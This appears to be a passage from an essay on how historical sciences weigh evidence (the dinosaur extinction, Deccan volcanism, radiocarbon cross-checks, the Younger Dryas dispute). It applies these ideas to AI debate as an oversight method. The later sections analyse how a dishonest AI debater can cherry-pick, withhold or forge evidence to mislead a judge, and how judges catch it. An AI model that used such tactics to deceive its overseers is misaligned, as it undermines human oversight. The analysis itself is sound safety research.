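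Cleland argues that the iridium was not evidence for or against the hypothesis that a disease killed the dinosaurs, since a pandemic could have struck shortly before or after an impact. On this view, paleontologists stopped taking the pandemic seriously only because its rivals explained more. But the iridium does seem to count against a pandemic, because the impact would then be a coincidence. Suppose an impact of this size happens once every hundred million years. If a disease killed the dinosaurs, the chance of an unrelated impact in the same hundred thousand years is about 0.001. If an impact killed them, an iridium layer is reasonably likely but not certain, because some meteorites contain little iridium and geological processes might have dispersed it since. If that chance is 0.3, the iridium is 300 times as likely under the impact hypothesis as under the pandemic hypothesis, which is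 the ratio in the table.

The iridium was much weaker evidence against volcanism, at least until fieldwork undermined the idea that eruptions could spread so much of it around the world. Shocked quartz, which Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported in the boundary clay in 1984, separated impact from volcanism. Its grains have sets of parallel fractures that cross one another. Fracturing quartz like this takes enormous pressure, and geologists knew of it only at meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Some researchers suggested that violent eruptions might do it too, which would make shocked quartz more probable under volcanism and so raise the small number in the ratio. Fieldwork didn't support them. The iridium and the quartz together convinced most geologists that a huge meteorite had struck.

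Geologists identified the crater later, in 1991, on the coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula and named it Chicxulub after a nearby town. *Researchers Narrow Down the Type of Meteorite that Killed the Dinosaurs* (Williams, 2026) gives its width as 180 kilometers. Cleland says that the crater was not the decisive evidence, although people sometimes describe it that way. Most geologists already believed in the impact, and a crater in one place is harder to connect with a worldwide extinction than a layer of debris found around the world.

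Failing to find a crater wouldn't have mattered much either. Oceans cover about 70% of the Earth, and an ocean crater would almost certainly have disappeared by now. That leaves roughly a 30% chance of a crater that anyone could find, so an unsuccessful search would have multiplied the odds of an impact by about 0.7.

### From the impact to the extinction

All this shows that a large meteorite hit the Earth. The claim that it killed the dinosaurs needs further evidence, and many paleontologists accepted the impact but not this claim. The fossils known at the time could not distinguish an extinction that took a few years from one that took 10,000 years, or perhaps 500,000. Some fossils even suggested that the extinction was well under way before the meteorite arrived.

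The claim that the impact caused the extinctions has to pass a hoop test, which is that the victims were still alive when the meteorite struck. Peter Ward looked for evidence of this in the fossils of ammonites, coiled-shelled relatives of squid that vanished at about the same time as the dinosaurs. In the cliffs of northern Spain, the highest ammonite he could find lay 10 meters below the boundary, which suggested that ammonites had died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. But a short way up the coast, in France, he found plenty of them within a meter of the boundary. Conditions in Spain had apparently turned bad for ammonites while they were still thriving nearby.

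The impact hypothesis required ammonites to be alive somewhere at the end of the Cretaceous, but not that their fossils be in any particular cliff. The failed search in Spain therefore had not really refuted it, and a single good find in France outweighed that search.

Plants provided some of the best evidence that the extinction was sudden. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant right up to the boundary and then disappears, and large numbers of fern spores appear above it. Ferns quickly colonize devastated land, as botanists have seen after disasters such as the eruption of Mount St. Helens. Studies of plankton also showed abrupt changes at the boundary.

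By then most paleontologists accepted that the impact had caused the extinction. No single fossil had persuaded them, and Cleland counts the whole body of new fossil evidence as a smoking gun. Such evidence is weaker if the different fossil records could share the same errors. In 2010 an international team reviewed 20 years of research and concluded that the impact was still the best explanation.

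### The Deccan Traps

Few supporters of the volcanic hypothesis still use eruptions to explain the iridium and the quartz. Most now accept that a meteorite struck, and ask how much of the extinction was due to the Deccan Traps, the vast lava fields that formed in India around the same time. *U-Pb constraints on pulsed eruption of the Deccan Traps* (Schoene, Eddy and colleagues, 2018) points out that four of the five worst mass extinctions of the past 541 million years coincided with eruptions of this kind, which suggests that the Deccan eruptions may have contributed.

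The eruptions can have helped cause the extinction only if they did enough damage before it, so researchers have put a lot of effort into dating the lava. Sprain, Renne and colleagues dated it in *The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*, using argon that had built up in the lava's crystals through radioactive decay. They concluded that the eruptions lasted nearly a million years and that about 75% of the lava came out after the boundary. Schoene and colleagues instead used the decay of uranium to lead to date zircon crystals, mostly from volcanic ash between the lava flows. They found four pulses of eruption, with about a 90% probability that one began tens of thousands of years before the extinction.

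The two teams published at about the same time, and National Geographic (2019) quotes Sprain as saying that they agreed more than they disagreed. Both estimated that at least half of the lava erupted after the impact. But their dating methods have slightly different biases, which makes it hard to compare their results to within tens of thousands of years. The argument depends on gaps of about that size.

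In November 2025 Vivek Kale and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result, that about 70% of the lava erupted before the boundary. According to Sciency Thoughts' *Reassessing the contribution of the Deccan Traps volcanism* (2025), earlier researchers had matched lava from distant parts of India by its chemistry, a method Kale's team considers unreliable. The team divided the Traps into six regions and dated them separately, relying heavily on fossils in the sediments between the flows. It also rejected some of the zircon dates, arguing that zircons can survive in magma and end up in younger rock. Kale's team puts more than a million cubic kilometers of lava before the boundary, compared with Sprain and colleagues' estimate of about 124,000.

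The title of Kale's paper says that volcanism caused the extinction, but the abstract claims only that volcanic gases "set the stage" for it. Creisler (2025) shared the abstract with a dinosaur mailing list in *Deccan volcanism contribution to K-Pg mass extinction (free pdf)*, and members of the list quickly noticed the difference.

Even if Kale's dates are right, the eruptions may not have killed much. If they were the main cause of the mass extinction, we would expect extinctions to increase while the volcanoes were most active, before the meteorite hit. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026), a geology blogger's reply to Kale, argues that the fossils show no such increase in plankton, ammonites, clams or snails. Some plankton species shrank and others moved, but diversity mostly held up. In North Dakota and Montana, dinosaur fossils are as common near the boundary as further down.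 Mammals there are a partial exception, because their mix of species changed twice during the last 650,000 years of the Cretaceous.

So the hypothesis that volcanism was the main killer comes close to failing a hoop test. Modeling also counts against it. In 2020, Alfio Chiarenza and colleagues combined climate models with data on where dinosaurs lived. In their simulations, the winter after the impact removed suitable habitat worldwide, while cooling from the eruptions left some near the equator.

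The more modest hypothesis, that volcanism weakened ecosystems and the meteorite then destroyed them, is harder to test. It predicts stress, not extinction, before the impact, and some plankton do show signs of stress. One reply is that the impact was so destructive that it made no difference how healthy the species had been. That may well be right, but we would expect a sudden extinction at the boundary either way, so this trace can't decide between the two views.

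The amount of lava may also be a poor guide to the damage. Sprain and colleagues found that the climate changed most during the smallest eruptions. They concluded that either the volcanoes weren't responsible for these changes or much of the gas escaped without much lava. More accurate dates for the lava would help, but they probably wouldn't end the argument.

Riddle (2026), in *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*, reports that fine dust may have trapped the heat from debris in the atmosphere, a different killing mechanism from the long winter in the models. We can be confident that the impact was the main cause of the extinction and still be unsure how the animals died.

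### When the true explanation isn't on the list

The main objection to Cleland's method is that, like Bayes' rule, it compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Suppose that in 1980 nobody had thought of an impact. The iridium would have ruled out most of the other explanations and left volcanism as clearly the best one. It would have met the definition of a smoking gun for volcanism, which most researchers now reject as the main cause.

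Adding a third hypothesis, C, to A and B from the earlier example shows numerically how badly this can go wrong. C explains the trace as well as A does.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of trace if true | Probability after finding trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.3 | 20% |
| B | 80% | 0.001 | 1% |
| C | 16% | 0.3 | 79% |

The odds of A against B have gone from 1:20 to 15:1, as before. Someone who had never heard of C would be about 94% sure of A, even though A is probably false.

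Cleland accepts the point and adds that humans may never think of the correct hypothesis. The traditional remedy is the method of multiple working hypotheses, which the geologist T. C. Chamberlin recommended in 1897. Researchers using it list all the reasonable explanations they can think of before favoring any. Chamberlin worried that people with only one theory become attached to it, as parents do to a child. A longer list also makes it easier to see that several causes might have worked together. Chamberlin's example was the Great Lakes, whose basins were shaped by rivers, glaciers and movements of the crust.

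According to Cleland, Chamberlin hoped to test each hypothesis severely and see which survived, whereas historical scientists mostly look for positive evidence for one of them. Both approaches work better with a long list of hypotheses.

This is good advice, but investigators can't list an explanation that no one has thought of yet. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury, like Uranus, strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. An unseen planet had been the answer for Uranus, so they searched for another one close to the Sun, which they named Vulcan. When they couldn't find it, they considered other possibilities, such as an uneven distribution of mass inside the Sun. All of these working hypotheses were wrong. The correct explanation, that Newton's theory of gravity was inaccurate, came only with Einstein.

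A likelihood ratio of 300 can come from probabilities of 0.3 and 0.001, or from 0.003 and 0.00001. In the second case, the trace is very surprising even if the better hypothesis is true, which is a reason to suspect that the list is missing a hypothesis. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it helps to check how probable the trace is under the better hypothesis too. This check wouldn't help with A, B and C, because A explains the trace well.

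### Debates between two fixed answers

A debate also compares hypotheses, often only two. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, each system chooses its own answer, but experimenters often assign the debaters two answers, one of which the experimenters know to be right. The right answer is then sure to be among those compared. Outside the laboratory, whoever writes the question may not know whether either answer is right.

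In a debate on whether an impact or volcanism killed the dinosaurs, the right answer might be that both did, or that the two were connected. Renne, Sprain and colleagues (2015) found that the Indian eruptions changed character at about the time of the impact, after which about 70% of the lava came out, and suggested that the two events might be related. Schoene and colleagues think this unlikely because, on their dates, the nearest pulse of eruptions had probably begun before the meteorite struck. But if Renne and colleagues were right, the impact would have caused some of the volcanic damage, and a debater who had to defend "impact" or "volcanism" could not give the judge that answer.

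Fixed answers also give the debaters little reason to mention a third explanation. Suppose one debater defends A, the other defends B, and both know about C. Telling the judge about C doesn't help the debater for B, because the odds of A against B are 15 to 1 with or without C. The debater for A has even less reason to mention it. So the judge may never hear of C, the explanation most likely to be true.

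If the question is instead whether A is true, yes or no, then C counts towards "no", and the debater on that side has a strong reason to raise it. A judge who learns about C goes from odds of 15 to 1 in favor of A to about 4 to 1 against. This seems a good reason to prefer yes-or-no questions when nobody is sure that the list is complete. The drawback is that when A is true, a dishonest debater can keep suggesting far-fetched alternatives that would explain the same trace, and the judge has to decide how likely each was to begin with.

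## When agreement between lines of evidence adds support

A likelihood ratio of 300 from a single trace is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Someone defending the hypothesis it counts against can question the laboratory, the date of the layer or the theory of how such traces form, and if one of these proves unreliable, so does the ratio. A second trace that relies on different assumptions makes the evidence much harder to dismiss. But agreement is easy to overrate. Ten traces that agree can be weaker evidence than five if, for example, the ten share an assumption and the five rely on different ones.

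### Consilience

In 1840, the philosopher and historian of science William Whewell used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases where a conclusion drawn from one class of facts coincides with a conclusion drawn from a different class. One of his examples was Newton's theory of gravity, which explained both the motions of the planets and the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated to orbits.

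In *Historical Reconstruction*, Forber and Griffith (2011) argue that claims about the deep past are supported mainly by consilience (agreement between lines of evidence), rather than by Cleland's smoking guns. To connect a trace with an event 66 million years ago, researchers need many auxiliary assumptions about, for example, how fast sediment built up and whether anything has altered the trace since. Many of these assumptions have only moderate support, and each line of evidence depends on all of its assumptions being true. If several lines reach the same answer through different assumptions, refuting one assumption removes only the lines that use it.

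On this account, two lines of evidence are more independent when they share fewer auxiliary assumptions. Their agreement also adds more support when both estimate a number, because two mistaken methods would probably give different numbers. For example, the team that found the end-Cretaceous iridium estimated the meteorite's diameter at 6.6 to 14 kilometers from the iridium and 7.5 kilometers from the thickness of the clay. Forber and Griffith note that these estimates were only partly independent, since both assumed that a certain fraction of the debris had stayed in the stratosphere. The crater later provided an estimate without that assumption. Craters are about twenty times as wide as the objects that make them, so the crater's width implies a meteorite about 9 kilometers in diameter.

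The philosopher Alison Wylie, who studies how archaeologists use evidence, asks for two kinds of independence. Different causal processes should have produced the traces, and the theories used to interpret them should come from different fields. For example, an archaeologist might date a hearth from its charcoal, using the physics of radioactive decay, and from the style of a pot beside it, using comparisons with pots from other sites. A mistake about radioactive decay wouldn't lead to a matching mistake about the pottery, unless archaeologists had used radiocarbon to date that style of pot. Wylie also requires each line of evidence to be sound on its own, since worthless methods add no support even when they are independent.

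### Past events that depend on one another

In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, Currie objects that Cleland, and Forber and Griffith, focus too much on links between past events and present traces. Historical scientists also use links between past events.

Currie's main example is the sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. Their bones indicate that they grew from about 5 kilograms to up to 50 tons in around 20 years, which seems too fast for a cold-blooded animal. But a warm-blooded animal that size would need a vast amount of food, and a 5-ton elephant already spends 16 hours a day feeding. So if sauropods were warm-blooded, they must have been very efficient eaters.

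Research on sauropods' necks and teeth provides separate evidence that they were warm-blooded. A long neck would have let a sauropod reach a lot of food without moving its body, and swallowing plants without chewing them saved time. Giant mammals can't have this combination because their specialized teeth need a large head, which would be too heavy for such a neck.

The same reasoning can connect events tens of millions of years apart. According to the snowball Earth hypothesis, the whole planet froze over at least twice before the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animals appeared. The ancestors of those animals must have survived the cold, which is some reason to think the freeze was incomplete.

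Currie does not offer this as a rival theory of how historical science works. Historical scientists are opportunists who use several methods, including looking for smoking guns and for independent lines of evidence. That seems right, but coherence between hypotheses only passes existing support from one to another.

Suppose we start by giving sauropods a 50% chance of having been warm-blooded, and a 90% chance of having been efficient eaters if they were warm-blooded but only 30% if they weren't. Evidence from their bones then raises the chance that they were warm-blooded to 90%, which raises the chance that they were efficient eaters from 60% to 84%. Citing this 84% as a further reason to think they were warm-blooded would count the bones twice. But if studies of their necks and teeth then show that they were efficient eaters, that is new evidence, and it raises the chance that they were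 warm-blooded to about 96%.

A coherent story can look much the same whether it rests on one piece of evidence or five. To find out which, we have to trace each part of the story back to its evidence.

### What independence requires

In one sense, good lines of evidence are never independent. They tend to agree because they all depend on the same fact. The independence that matters is between their errors. Given whether the hypothesis is true or false, learning that one line is wrong should not change the chance that another is wrong. When this condition holds, their likelihood ratios multiply:

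combined ratio = ratio for line 1 × ratio for line 2 × ...

In the rain example, a wheelbarrow full of water had a likelihood ratio of 40. Suppose a neighbor's wheelbarrow, which fills equally often, is full too. If the two gardeners water their plants separately, the combined ratio is 40 × 40 = 1,600. But if one sprinkler reaches both gardens, on a dry night either both wheelbarrows fill or neither does. If rain also fills either both or neither, the second wheelbarrow adds nothing and the ratio is still 40.

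Telling these two situations apart requires knowing how water gets into barrows, including whether there is a sprinkler, because the water looks the same in both.

Lines of evidence can also be independent with respect to one kind of error but not another. Forber and Griffith use the iridium measurements to show this. A local disturbance might have altered the clay at one site, but it would be unlikely to have done the same in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand, so agreement among the sites is evidence against that error. But if the iridium had come out of seawater all over the world, every site would show the same excess, and measuring more sites wouldn't help rule this out. Geologists needed a different kind of evidence, which they found in the rock just above the clay. The seawater process should have left unusually little iridium there, but the rock showed no such shortage.

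### The cost of a shared flaw

Suppose each line of evidence has a 0.9 probability of supporting a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true, and a 0.3 probability if it is false. One supporting line then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten independent supporting lines have a combined ratio of 3^10, or 59,049, which would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 59 to 1.

Now add a 5% chance that the lines share a flaw which makes all of them support the hypothesis whether or not it is true. If n lines agree, the ratio is

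(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^n) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^n)

| Lines that all agree | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 3.3 |

With the possible flaw, the ratio peaks at five lines and then falls. If the hypothesis is false, five sound lines would almost never all support it, so nearly all the remaining chance of agreement comes from the flaw, and adding lines doesn't reduce that chance. If the hypothesis is true, adding lines does make agreement less likely, because each sound line has a 10% chance of not supporting it. Twenty sound lines would all support a true hypothesis only about 12% of the time, so a flaw becomes a more likely explanation as the number of unanimous lines grows.

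Using better lines of evidence helps only up to a point. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of unanimous agreement is at least 5%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20, no matter how many lines there are or how good they are. Investigating the shared flaw is more useful. If researchers cut the chance of that flaw from 5% to 0.5%, the ratio for ten agreeing lines rises from 7.6 to about 70. If they instead add ten more agreeing lines and the chance of the flaw stays at 5%, the ratio falls from 7.6 to 3.3.

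The case can be much stronger when one line of evidence disagrees than when all of them agree. If nine lines support the hypothesis and one doesn't, the flaw can't be present, because it would have made all ten agree. The ratio is then about 2,800. This overstates the benefit, since real flaws rarely make every line agree. If the flaw makes each line agree only 95% of the time, the ratio is about 24 when one line disagrees and 12 when none do.

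*Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) works through several examples of this effect. In one, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. They test it for a trace element found in British clay, but the test is wrong 30% of the time. Also, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element to their clay, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If the two origins are equally likely before testing, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive tests with no negatives, but falls to about 62% after twenty.

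Gunn and colleagues illustrate this with police identity parades, using data from experiments in which people watched a staged crime. Witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time, and the paper estimates that they would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and 1% of parades are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty, then no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

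Gunn and colleagues also discuss a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to convict. The Talmud explains the rule by saying that a sentence must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, because unanimity may mean something has gone wrong with the trial. They admit their exact figures are unlikely to be right, partly because judges discuss cases with one another.

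Confidence doesn't always keep falling. If a faulty test still carries some information, enough results will reveal both the fault and the right answer. In the pot example, though, a contaminated pot tests positive equally often whether it is British or Italian, so further testing can't help.

### Lines that partly overlap

Often lines of evidence are neither fully independent nor certain to fail together. A common way to describe such cases is to estimate how many independent lines they are worth:

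effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of lines and r is the correlation between the errors of any two, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. With r = 0.1, ten lines are worth about five independent ones. Even a very small correlation has a large effect when there are many lines. With r = 0.01, a hundred lines are worth about 50 independent ones, a thousand are worth 91, and no number is worth more than 100.

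*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, applies this formula to a debate protocol that assumes independent evidence. The post points out that checking lines of evidence one at a time won't reveal that their errors are correlated. Suppose eleven tests are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about six times in a million. If they always fail together, a majority will be wrong 5% of the time. Each test has the same error rate in both cases, so detecting the difference requires comparing the tests' mistakes on the same questions.

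The effective number can also make the evidence look more reliable than it is. It is the number of independent lines whose average would be equally precise, and it doesn't measure the chance that most of the lines are wrong at once. If each line is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of 91 independent lines would almost never be wrong. But a correlation of 0.01 could come from a rare failure that affects many lines together. By the reasoning in the forum post, a majority could then be wrong in up to about one case in 430, even with an unlimited number of lines.

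### Cross-checking radiocarbon

Radiocarbon dating illustrates how researchers can establish that errors in different lines of evidence are unlikely to occur together. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, until they die. Half of what remains then decays about every 5,730 years. Scientists can use the amount left to calculate how long ago an organism died, up to about 60,000 years, if they know how much it started with.

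Scientists using radiocarbon dating at first assumed that the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere had been constant. Bokulich explains in *Calibration, Coherence, and Consilience in Radiometric Measures of Geologic Time* that it has varied with the Earth's magnetic field, the Sun's activity and the movement of carbon between air, land and sea. The proportion is also lower in the oceans than in the air, so surface plankton appear about 400 years older than land organisms that died at the same time.

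To correct the dates, researchers needed objects whose age they could find independently. Trees work well because most add one ring a year. Researchers have counted back 13,900 years without a gap by matching patterns of wide and narrow rings in wood from trees whose lifetimes overlapped. They can measure the carbon-14 in a ring of known age and work out how much the air contained when the ring grew. For earlier periods, they use sediment from Lake Suigetsu in Japan, where a visible layer settles each year and often traps leaves.

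Corals provide another check, because scientists can also date them from the decay of uranium to thorium. In 1990 Edouard Bard and colleagues compared uranium-thorium and radiocarbon dates for corals from Barbados. For corals about 20,000 years old, the radiocarbon dates were too young by as much as 3,500 years.

These methods go wrong for different reasons. A tree may fail to grow a ring, or someone may match two logs incorrectly. Part of the lake sediment may be missing. Uranium may leak into or out of a coral after it dies. It's hard to think of anything that would upset a ring count in Europe and also move just enough uranium in a Caribbean reef to give the same wrong answer. Researchers can say this only because they know how rings, sediments and corals form. The methods still share some assumptions, including those made in measuring carbon-14, and corals also need a correction for the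 age of carbon in the sea.

Disagreements have been useful too. The first core from Lake Suigetsu gave results that differed from other records by much more than chance would explain. The layers had been hard to count, and there were gaps of unknown length between sections of the core. Researchers later drilled four parallel sets of cores so that one set could cover the gaps in another.

However, once researchers have used the Suigetsu layers to correct radiocarbon dates, agreement between a corrected date and the Suigetsu count no longer independently supports either. Bokulich notes that agreement with a Swedish series of lake layers would still add support if nobody had used that series to make the correction.

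Geologists faced the same choice with much older rocks. Two radiometric dating methods, uranium-lead and argon-argon, gave different dates for events such as the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period. Geologists looked for the source of error in each method separately rather than adjusting one to match the other, which would have made later agreement between them meaningless. The corrections contributed to a 2012 revision of the official geological time scale, which moved a quarter of its boundaries, almost half of them by more than 4 million years.

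Even well-calibrated dates can share a flaw. Radiocarbon shows when a tree died, which may be long before anyone used the wood. If the builders of a house reused old timber, ten laboratories could date ten of its beams and agree on an age a century too old. Dating an eleventh beam wouldn't help much. Burnt grain from the hearth would be better evidence, since people usually eat grain within a few years of harvesting it.

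### The Younger Dryas dispute

About 12,900 years ago, as the last ice age was ending, much of the Northern Hemisphere turned cold again for some 1,200 years, a period called the Younger Dryas. Many climate scientists think meltwater from the ice sheets caused the cooling by weakening the ocean currents that carry heat north. In 2007 Richard Firestone and colleagues proposed that a comet or asteroid had exploded over North America, setting off the cold period and helping to wipe out mammoths and other large animals.

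Researchers reported many markers from a thin layer at sites across the continent, including iridium, magnetic grains, tiny spherules, soot and microscopic diamonds. If these markers are independent, the case for an impact looks much like the one for the end-Cretaceous impact.

Critics have disputed both the markers and their dates. Todd Surovell and colleagues looked for the magnetic spherules at seven sites in 2009 and could not reproduce the reported peaks. Other researchers argued that some carbon spherules were fungal remains and that some of the supposed diamonds were other forms of carbon. In 2014 David Meltzer and colleagues reviewed the dates of 29 sites and concluded that only three reliably matched the start of the cold period.

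Jeffrey Pigati and colleagues suggested that the markers might share a flaw. At many of the original sites, the markers lie at the base of a "black mat", a dark layer of soil that forms in wet ground. Pigati's team found high levels of iridium and magnetic spherules in or under similar mats in the American Southwest and Chile that range in age from about 6,000 to more than 40,000 years. If wetlands gradually collect these materials from ordinary cosmic dust, several markers would occur together at many sites without any impact. More sites of the same kind would then add little support, as with the iridium and seawater.

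The hypothesis still has defenders. Malcolm LeCompte and colleagues found the spherules at sites where Surovell's team had not, and blamed the earlier failure on departures from the original procedure. James Kennett and colleagues analyzed dates from 23 sites and found them consistent with a single event. Perhaps the most interesting trace is a platinum spike from close to the start of the cooling, which Michail Petaev and colleagues reported in a Greenland ice core in 2013. Wetlands can't have concentrated platinum in an ice sheet, so this line of evidence doesn't share the proposed flaw. But the platinum might have come from a volcano or a fairly small meteorite, and it doesn't show that an impact changed the climate or killed mammoths.

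Nobody has found a crater of the right age. One candidate under the Greenland ice turned out to be about 58 million years old. The lack of a crater is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since an object that exploded in the air might not have left one.

Vance Holliday and colleagues published what they called a comprehensive refutation in 2023, which supporters of the impact hypothesis rejected. The critics' case seems stronger so far, mainly because so many of the markers depend on the same layers and on disputed dates.

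The two sides may also find it hard to see which assumptions their own evidence shares. *Convergence arguments in the philosophy of science* (2026) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that researchers with the same background assumptions are unlikely to notice the part those assumptions play. As one remedy, laboratories with no stake in the dispute could analyze samples without knowing which came from the boundary layer. That would guard against biased identification, but if a wetland had collected the spherules, every laboratory would still find them.

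## What changes when an advocate selects or fakes the evidence

Geologists can usually assume that nobody arranged the rocks to mislead them. Erosion destroys traces regardless of which hypothesis they support, and a wetland collects spherules whether or not anyone has a theory about comets. A debater, however, chooses what the judge sees and gains from misleading the judge, which changes how strongly even a genuine trace supports a claim.

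### Choosing which traces to show

Suppose ten traces of a disputed event survive. Each independently points to the true answer with probability 0.8, and otherwise to the false one. A single trace then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

If the judge examines two traces at random and both favor answer A, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. If an advocate for A picks the two traces instead, the advocate will almost certainly find two that favor A when A is true, but will also find at least two in 62% of cases when A is false. The ratio is therefore only 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6. Even if the judge sees the same two traces, the ratio is about a tenth as large when the advocate picks them.

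This is roughly the judge's position in consultancy. In a debate, an opponent can present traces for the other side. The table shows what happens if each debater can present up to k traces that favor their own answer.

| Most traces each side can show (k) | Honest side shows more | Tie | Liar shows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 89% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% | under 0.1% |
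| 4 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

When k is 2, most debates end in a tie because the liar needs only two good traces and usually has them, even though the full set of ten usually favors the truth by a wide margin. When k is 5, the liar nearly always runs out of good traces first. If the judge decides for whoever shows more traces and tosses a coin after a tie, the honest advantage is 38 percentage points when k is 2 and 96 points when k is 5.

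A careful judge can also learn from what a debater fails to show. Suppose each debater may show at most two traces, and each trace favors one side by a factor of 4. If the first debater shows two and the second shows only one, counting them gives a ratio of 4 in favor of the first. But a judge who knows that there are ten traces, and that both debaters have seen them all, can infer that the second debater had only one favorable trace to show and that the other nine favor the first. The ratio is then 4^8, or 65,536.

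All this assumes that the judge can check both the traces and what they imply. If the judge can check neither, the liar will invent whatever traces are missing. Both sides then always show k traces, so the honest side loses its lead however large k is. A judge who can check the traces but not the inferences from them may not be much better off, because the liar can't invent traces but can still present a genuine one that favors the truth as favoring the lie.

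Imperfect checking can still help a lot. With k = 5, suppose the judge spots each invented trace half the time, and a debater caught inventing one loses. A typical liar has two genuine traces and has to invent three, and the chance that all three pass is only 1 in 8. Over all cases, the honest debater wins outright about 81% of the time, and nearly all the rest are ties. This assumes that the judge's chances of spotting each fake are independent. If the liar makes all the fakes by one method, so that the judge spots either all of them or none, the honest debater wins outright only 48% of the time.

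### When parties can withhold evidence but not forge it

Economists have studied how much a decision maker can learn from people who care about the decision and can hide evidence but not fake it.

A used-car sale illustrates the basic argument. The seller has an inspection report that grades the car from 1 to 5, and can hide the report but not alter it. A seller with a 5 will show the report. Buyers will then assume that a hidden grade is 4 or lower, so a seller with a 4 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing the report, so buyers can infer that a hidden grade is a 1.

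This works only if buyers know that the report exists and what the seller wants, and are suspicious enough to assume the worst. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a decision maker with this sort of knowledge and sophistication may not need competing advocates. Competition doesn't generally protect a decision maker without that knowledge and sophistication from mistakes, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because whenever the decision maker is about to make one, someone who would lose by it can produce the evidence against it.

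This is encouraging for debate, where the debaters' interests are completely opposed. However, the debaters must have the evidence that would correct the mistake, and they must be able to show enough of it, which they often can't when k is 2. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a 1994 model by Hyun Song Shin in which each party learns only some of the facts and reports only those that help its case. A silent party may then be hiding bad news or may have no news. Disputes about the distant past are often like this, because a missing trace may not have survived.

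Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that surprisingly little has to be provable for a decision maker to learn the truth if the speakers have conflicting preferences, even when the decision maker knows little else about them. An earlier version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, includes trials and political debates among its examples. A simple way to use limited proof is to believe one party's claim unless the other refutes it. The opponent then only has to prove that the claim is false, not establish the whole truth. The rule fails if some false claim can't be refuted with the proof available.

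Glazer and Rubinstein model a debate in which the listener has time to hear only two facts in total, out of five. Each fact favors one of two sides, and the side with at least three should win. Debaters can't lie and can reveal only facts that help them. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that give the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

If one speaker presents both facts, the obvious rule, that any two favorable facts win, gives the wrong verdict in ten combinations. A better rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two and requires both facts to come from the same group, which reduces the mistakes to four. If two debaters each present one fact at the same time, the best rule results in five mistakes on average. If the second debater can respond to the first, the best rule results in three. So in this model an opponent helps a little,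 but only when the opponent can reply.

Under the best rule for debaters who speak in turn, whether a reply succeeds depends on which fact it answers, even though all five facts are equally informative. People seem to have a similar intuition. In one experiment, 38 students imagined arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it had deteriorated in Bangkok. They could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Improvement in Manila is no stronger evidence than improvement in the other cities, but someone who answers Bangkok with Brussels seems to be admitting that education got worse in Manila too.

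The best rule is an odd list of which fact can answer which, and nobody would use it in practice. If the rule can depend only on whether a city is in the Far East, the best two-sided debate leads to seven mistakes, while hearing the single speaker still leads to only four. So an opponent doesn't guarantee better verdicts when the listener's rule is crude.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that makes no mistakes. The first debater names three facts he claims are favorable, and the second wins by proving that one of them isn't. The listener has to check only one fact. The same method works with the ten traces if the first debater names six and the second tries to refute one. A judge who checks that single trace is right 98% of the time, exactly as often as one who counts all ten and tosses a coin after a tie. The game with the hidden photograph and the single revealed pixel relies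 on the same idea. This method requires an opponent who knows all the evidence and a judge who can check whichever piece the opponent picks.

### Forgery

People can fake evidence, but doing so may be expensive. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a legal system in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how the person actually behaved. Fakeable evidence can still be useful in this system, as long as faking it costs more than producing it honestly. Sanchirico even argues that unfakeable evidence is unlikely to be the best choice, though the system aims to deter bad behavior rather than find the truth.

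Someone who wants to prove that it rained overnight only has to collect traces the rain left, while someone who wants to fake the rain has to fill a wheelbarrow with water, soak the lawn, and explain why the neighbor's wheelbarrow is empty and the river hasn't risen. Just as a criminal has to remove many traces to hide a crime, a forger has to create many traces to fake an event. Each false trace takes separate work and has to agree with all the others, including genuine ones the forger doesn't control. However, the forger only has to fake the traces that somebody will check.

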